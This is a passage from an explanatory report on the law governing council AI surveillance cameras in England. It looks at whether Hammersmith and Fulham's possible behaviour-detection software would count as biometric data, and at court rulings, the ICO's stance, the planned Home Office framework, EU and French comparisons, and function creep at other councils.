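This question was narrower than whether facial recognition is acceptable. The law firm CMS, in its summary *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), notes that the claimants did not argue that LFR was inherently unlawful or that the police had no power to use it. They argued only that officers had too much discretion. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks this framing left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High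 Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned. No appeal ruling has been found.

Both this case and *Bridges* were about police forces comparing faces with watchlists, so neither decides whether a council may use behaviour detection. The police have broad common-law powers to prevent crime, while a council has only the powers Parliament has given it. The judges considered whom the police could look for and where. Behaviour detection has no watchlist, so a court would instead have to consider which conduct triggers an alert, on which cameras, and what happens after one.

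In both cases the judges also had written policies to examine. For behaviour detection in Hammersmith and Fulham, the public has only the cabinet report's catch-all reference to "other tools". A court might accept a less detailed policy for this than for LFR, because courts expect more precise rules for more intrusive measures, and scoring a movement is arguably less intrusive than identifying a face. But a function called "suspicious behaviour" would leave nearly every decision about what to flag to whoever set it up, which looks much like the discretion for which South Wales Police lost its case.

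### When behaviour data are biometric data

The UK GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Biometric data get the extra protection given to "special category" data only when an organisation uses them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" somebody.

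Facial recognition meets both conditions. The software measures a face and turns it into a template, a set of numbers it can compare with those of other faces. The High Court, which first heard the *Bridges* case in 2019, held that this was sensitive processing even for passers-by who were not on the watchlist, because the software had to distinguish them from the people who were.

When a man shoves another man at a bus stop, the software extracts the positions of his joints, which are physical characteristics. But a few seconds of a moving stick figure will rarely distinguish him from every other man of his build, and the council isn't trying to identify him at that point. The data would therefore most likely count as ordinary personal data.

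His lawyer could argue otherwise, because the tracker gives the two men different identity numbers and the 2019 ruling treated telling people apart as part of identifying them. Some software can also recognise people by their walk. The council could answer that its tracker separates people mainly by where they are standing and drops the number when they leave the picture. That seems the better argument, at least if the software doesn't use the shape or movement of the man's body to follow him to the next camera.

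If the operator who gets the alert selects the man's face and searches for it on other cameras, RFR creates a template and the biometric rules begin to apply. Some search systems might instead create templates of every face in advance to save time. The rules would then cover everyone in the footage, including people no operator ever searched for.

| Function | What the software produces | Likely legal status |
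|---|---|---|
| LFR and RFR | Face templates for comparison | Special category biometric data |
| Following a person by clothing | A description of what they are wearing | Ordinary personal data |
| Following a person by gait or build | Measurements of the body that may single them out | Probably special category biometric data |
| Detecting fights | Positions, stick figures and a score | Ordinary personal data, perhaps also data about an alleged offence |
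| Detecting falls | The same, with a different score | Ordinary personal data, perhaps also health data |

The last two rows are less certain than the first. Data protection law gives extra protection to information about alleged offences, and an "aggression" alert about a recognisable person comes close to an allegation. A record that somebody collapsed may reveal health information, which is special category data. Records from fall detection, the most benign function on Big Brother Watch's list, could therefore be more likely to qualify for special protection than records of suspicious behaviour.

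To use special category data, the council needs an additional legal ground, such as a substantial public interest in preventing unlawful acts, and normally a document explaining how it complies. For ordinary personal data, it mainly has to show that the processing is necessary for a public task. The law is therefore stricter about LFR than about behaviour detection, although behaviour detection could produce more false alerts in an hour than the 12 that LFR produced in London in 2025.

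The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Ryder Review* (2022), an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, called live facial recognition "merely the technology that has the most focus currently". It recommended a law covering biometrics that classify people as well as those that identify them. Under such a law, the council could not avoid the stricter rules on the grounds that its software does not identify people.

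### The Information Commissioner's position

The ICO supports police use of facial recognition and other biometric technologies if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent and has effective safeguards. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argued that data protection law must remain central to any new regime. The ICO also wanted legislation to be more specific about how law enforcement may use these tools, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*.

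The ICO has been warier of software that infers what people feel. In October 2022 it warned organisations about immature systems that analyse emotions from signals such as gaze, facial movements and gait, because they could discriminate against people. That warning would apply to software claimed to recognise an aggressive mood, but less clearly to software that detects only punches and kicks.

### The promised legislation

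The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, maintained that the police could already use facial recognition lawfully, but accepted that a large expansion called for more specific rules. Big Brother Watch disputes the first point. Its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complained that facial recognition had spread without specific legislation, and that the use of inferential technology was growing too.

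The Home Office consultation asked about software that infers behaviour. A summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade body, *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, lists "inferential technologies that analyse behaviour or emotions" among the possible subjects of a new law. Computer Weekly quotes the Home Office describing algorithms that could "help police spot behaviour associated with criminal activity" or identify people who might be suicidal. Such software is close to what TfL tried at Willesden Green and what Hammersmith and Fulham may be considering.

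Several respondents wanted the law to cover councils. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed that it apply to any tool that public bodies, including local authorities, use for law enforcement to identify, classify or infer things about people. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), from a research project based at Northumbria University, argued that a police-only law would leave out "equally intrusive activities" by others. It also called for an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance. Privacy International proposed prohibiting some uses, including inferential technologies.

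The government published its decision on 4 November 2026. The Home Office promises a statutory framework for "law enforcement and other public bodies" in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), with a new oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would apply in England and Wales to biometric systems used for law enforcement or for certain safeguarding work. It would almost certainly cover the council's LFR cameras.

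Behaviour detection is a harder case. The framework is to cover "similar technologies" as well as biometrics, and the Home Office's *Options assessment* listed regulating inferential tools among its aims. But some of the promised safeguards make sense only for facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the police will be able to use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Computer Weekly reports that a coalition of campaigners wants a similar test, which would require the police to show that the person they are seeking will be at the proposed location. Neither test could restrict a fight detector, because it isn't used to find a particular person.

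Other safeguards would be easier to apply to councils. The Home Office says law enforcement will have to use technology that has passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. It also says the new watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. If the bill gave the watchdog the same power over councils, it would fill the largest gap in the present code.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Webster expects the framework to extend across public services and wants Parliament to be able to add technologies later, partly because video analytics "will radically evolve the capabilities of traditional surveillance cameras". But Webster asked who would judge whether a particular use worked and was acceptable, and what necessity and proportionality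 would mean in practice. These are most of the questions a law on behaviour detection would need to settle.

The measures are due to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament on 17 November. Eight days later, the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) does not mention council cameras. After the bill passes, the government still has to set up the regulator and work with it to write a code of practice, so Hammersmith and Fulham could probably run behaviour detection under the existing rules for a year or more.

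Peters reported in September that councils across England have asked for more regulation while increasing their use of facial recognition (*Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*, 2026).

### The European Union and France

The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, defines biometric data without requiring that the data can identify anyone, so a stick figure extracted from street footage could count. The Act classes systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from such data as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for them. Software that flags suspicious behaviour might well qualify, because suspicion concerns a person's intentions. A punch detector probably would not qualify on this ground, since the Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements.

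French public bodies need more explicit permission. In 2022 the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, said they could not use such software to detect offences without a specific law. A law of May 2023 allowed a trial of the software at large events, but prohibited facial recognition and any processing of biometric data. A government decree then listed eight kinds of situation that the software could flag. The list did not include fights, and adding them would have required a new decree.

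French politicians have since loosened the limits with the extension to 2030, but this required a vote in Parliament. In Hammersmith and Fulham, an officer might be able to add aggression detection by approving an order or changing a setting.

### Whether uses stay within what councillors approved

The buyer of an AI camera can often switch on further functions after the purchase, which may require no new equipment and no vote.

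Data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, but not tightly enough to stop the council from adding new kinds of alerts. If the council says its cameras are for preventing crime, an alert for aggression serves the same purpose as an alert for knives. The 2025 Act also made it easier to reuse data for detecting crime or protecting vulnerable people, because it treats these purposes as compatible with the original one. The duty to review the impact assessment is a better safeguard, but the public can check the review only if the council publishes the result.

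It can be hard to find out what a council's cameras are doing, as North Tyneside shows. Facial recognition watchlists run on all 193 of the cameras concerned there, and Northumbria Police can ask the council to add people to these lists. The council told Liberty Investigates that its use of CCTV was proportionate and subject to "appropriate governance and oversight". But Helen Bell, a Green councillor in the area, complained that the council had not been clear about the exact nature of the cameras, and residents are unlikely to have known much more than she did.

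Preston council said its system helped to deter and detect crime, anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression, while its community safety lead, Connor Dwyer, said it was for protecting council premises, staff and visitors. Both can be true, but the first purpose would justify using the system almost anywhere in the city, and the second only around council buildings. Of the council's 130 facial recognition cameras, 129 lack a watchlist, but the council could add one to them if no further technical work is needed.

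Both councils failed to consult the public, which is hard to reconcile with the code's guidance. There is no evidence that either had promised not to use facial recognition, so neither clearly broke its word. Three more authorities, Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire, told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition and later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. They may have misunderstood the question or changed their systems, but some councils may be unsure what their cameras can do.

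Brent, in north-west London, has been more open about its cameras for catching fly-tippers, some of which cover council-managed estates. Brent Council boasted that one camera caught three offences in 24 hours: a dumped fish tank, cardboard thrown onto the pavement, and a man who threw rubbish across a footway instead of using a bin. The last is closer to littering than to what most people think of as fly-tipping. Many residents would be glad the council caught him, but his case shows how a camera justified by a serious nuisance can also lead to penalties for a smaller one, without anyone changing the software.

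Supporters of Hammersmith and Fulham's plan can answer that a published policy and cabinet approval would prevent this kind of drift. This argument has some merit, because the council dropped its 2024 position on facial recognition through a public cabinet decision, and opposition councillors had a chance to object. A policy that listed the permitted functions and required another vote to add one would constrain the council. It would be stronger if it also explicitly ruled some functions out.

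The cabinet report is a weaker constraint because of its catch-all. To show that the software does only what councillors agreed to, the council would need to produce:

- the specification it gave the supplier, and the list of functions it has paid for;
- the impact assessment for each function, with the dates of any revisions;
- a policy stating who can approve a new function or a lower alert threshold;
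- the system's own record of which functions were active on which cameras, and who changed them;
- its agreement with the Metropolitan Police on access to live pictures, searches and watchlists.

The specification would also resolve much of the uncertainty about Big Brother Watch's documents. The system's record is the hardest to replace, because a council can write an excellent policy and still not notice that an engineer left a function on after a demonstration.

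Residents can ask for most of this under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Dover District Council received a request about AI-enabled cameras that asked what each system detects, how many cameras use it, how many alerts it raised and how many of those a person confirmed as genuine. In its published answer, Dover said it had no such technology and no approved plans for any. Hammersmith and Fulham would normally have 20 working days to answer the same questions. It could withhold details if releasing them would harm crime prevention or a supplier's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed that in disclosure.
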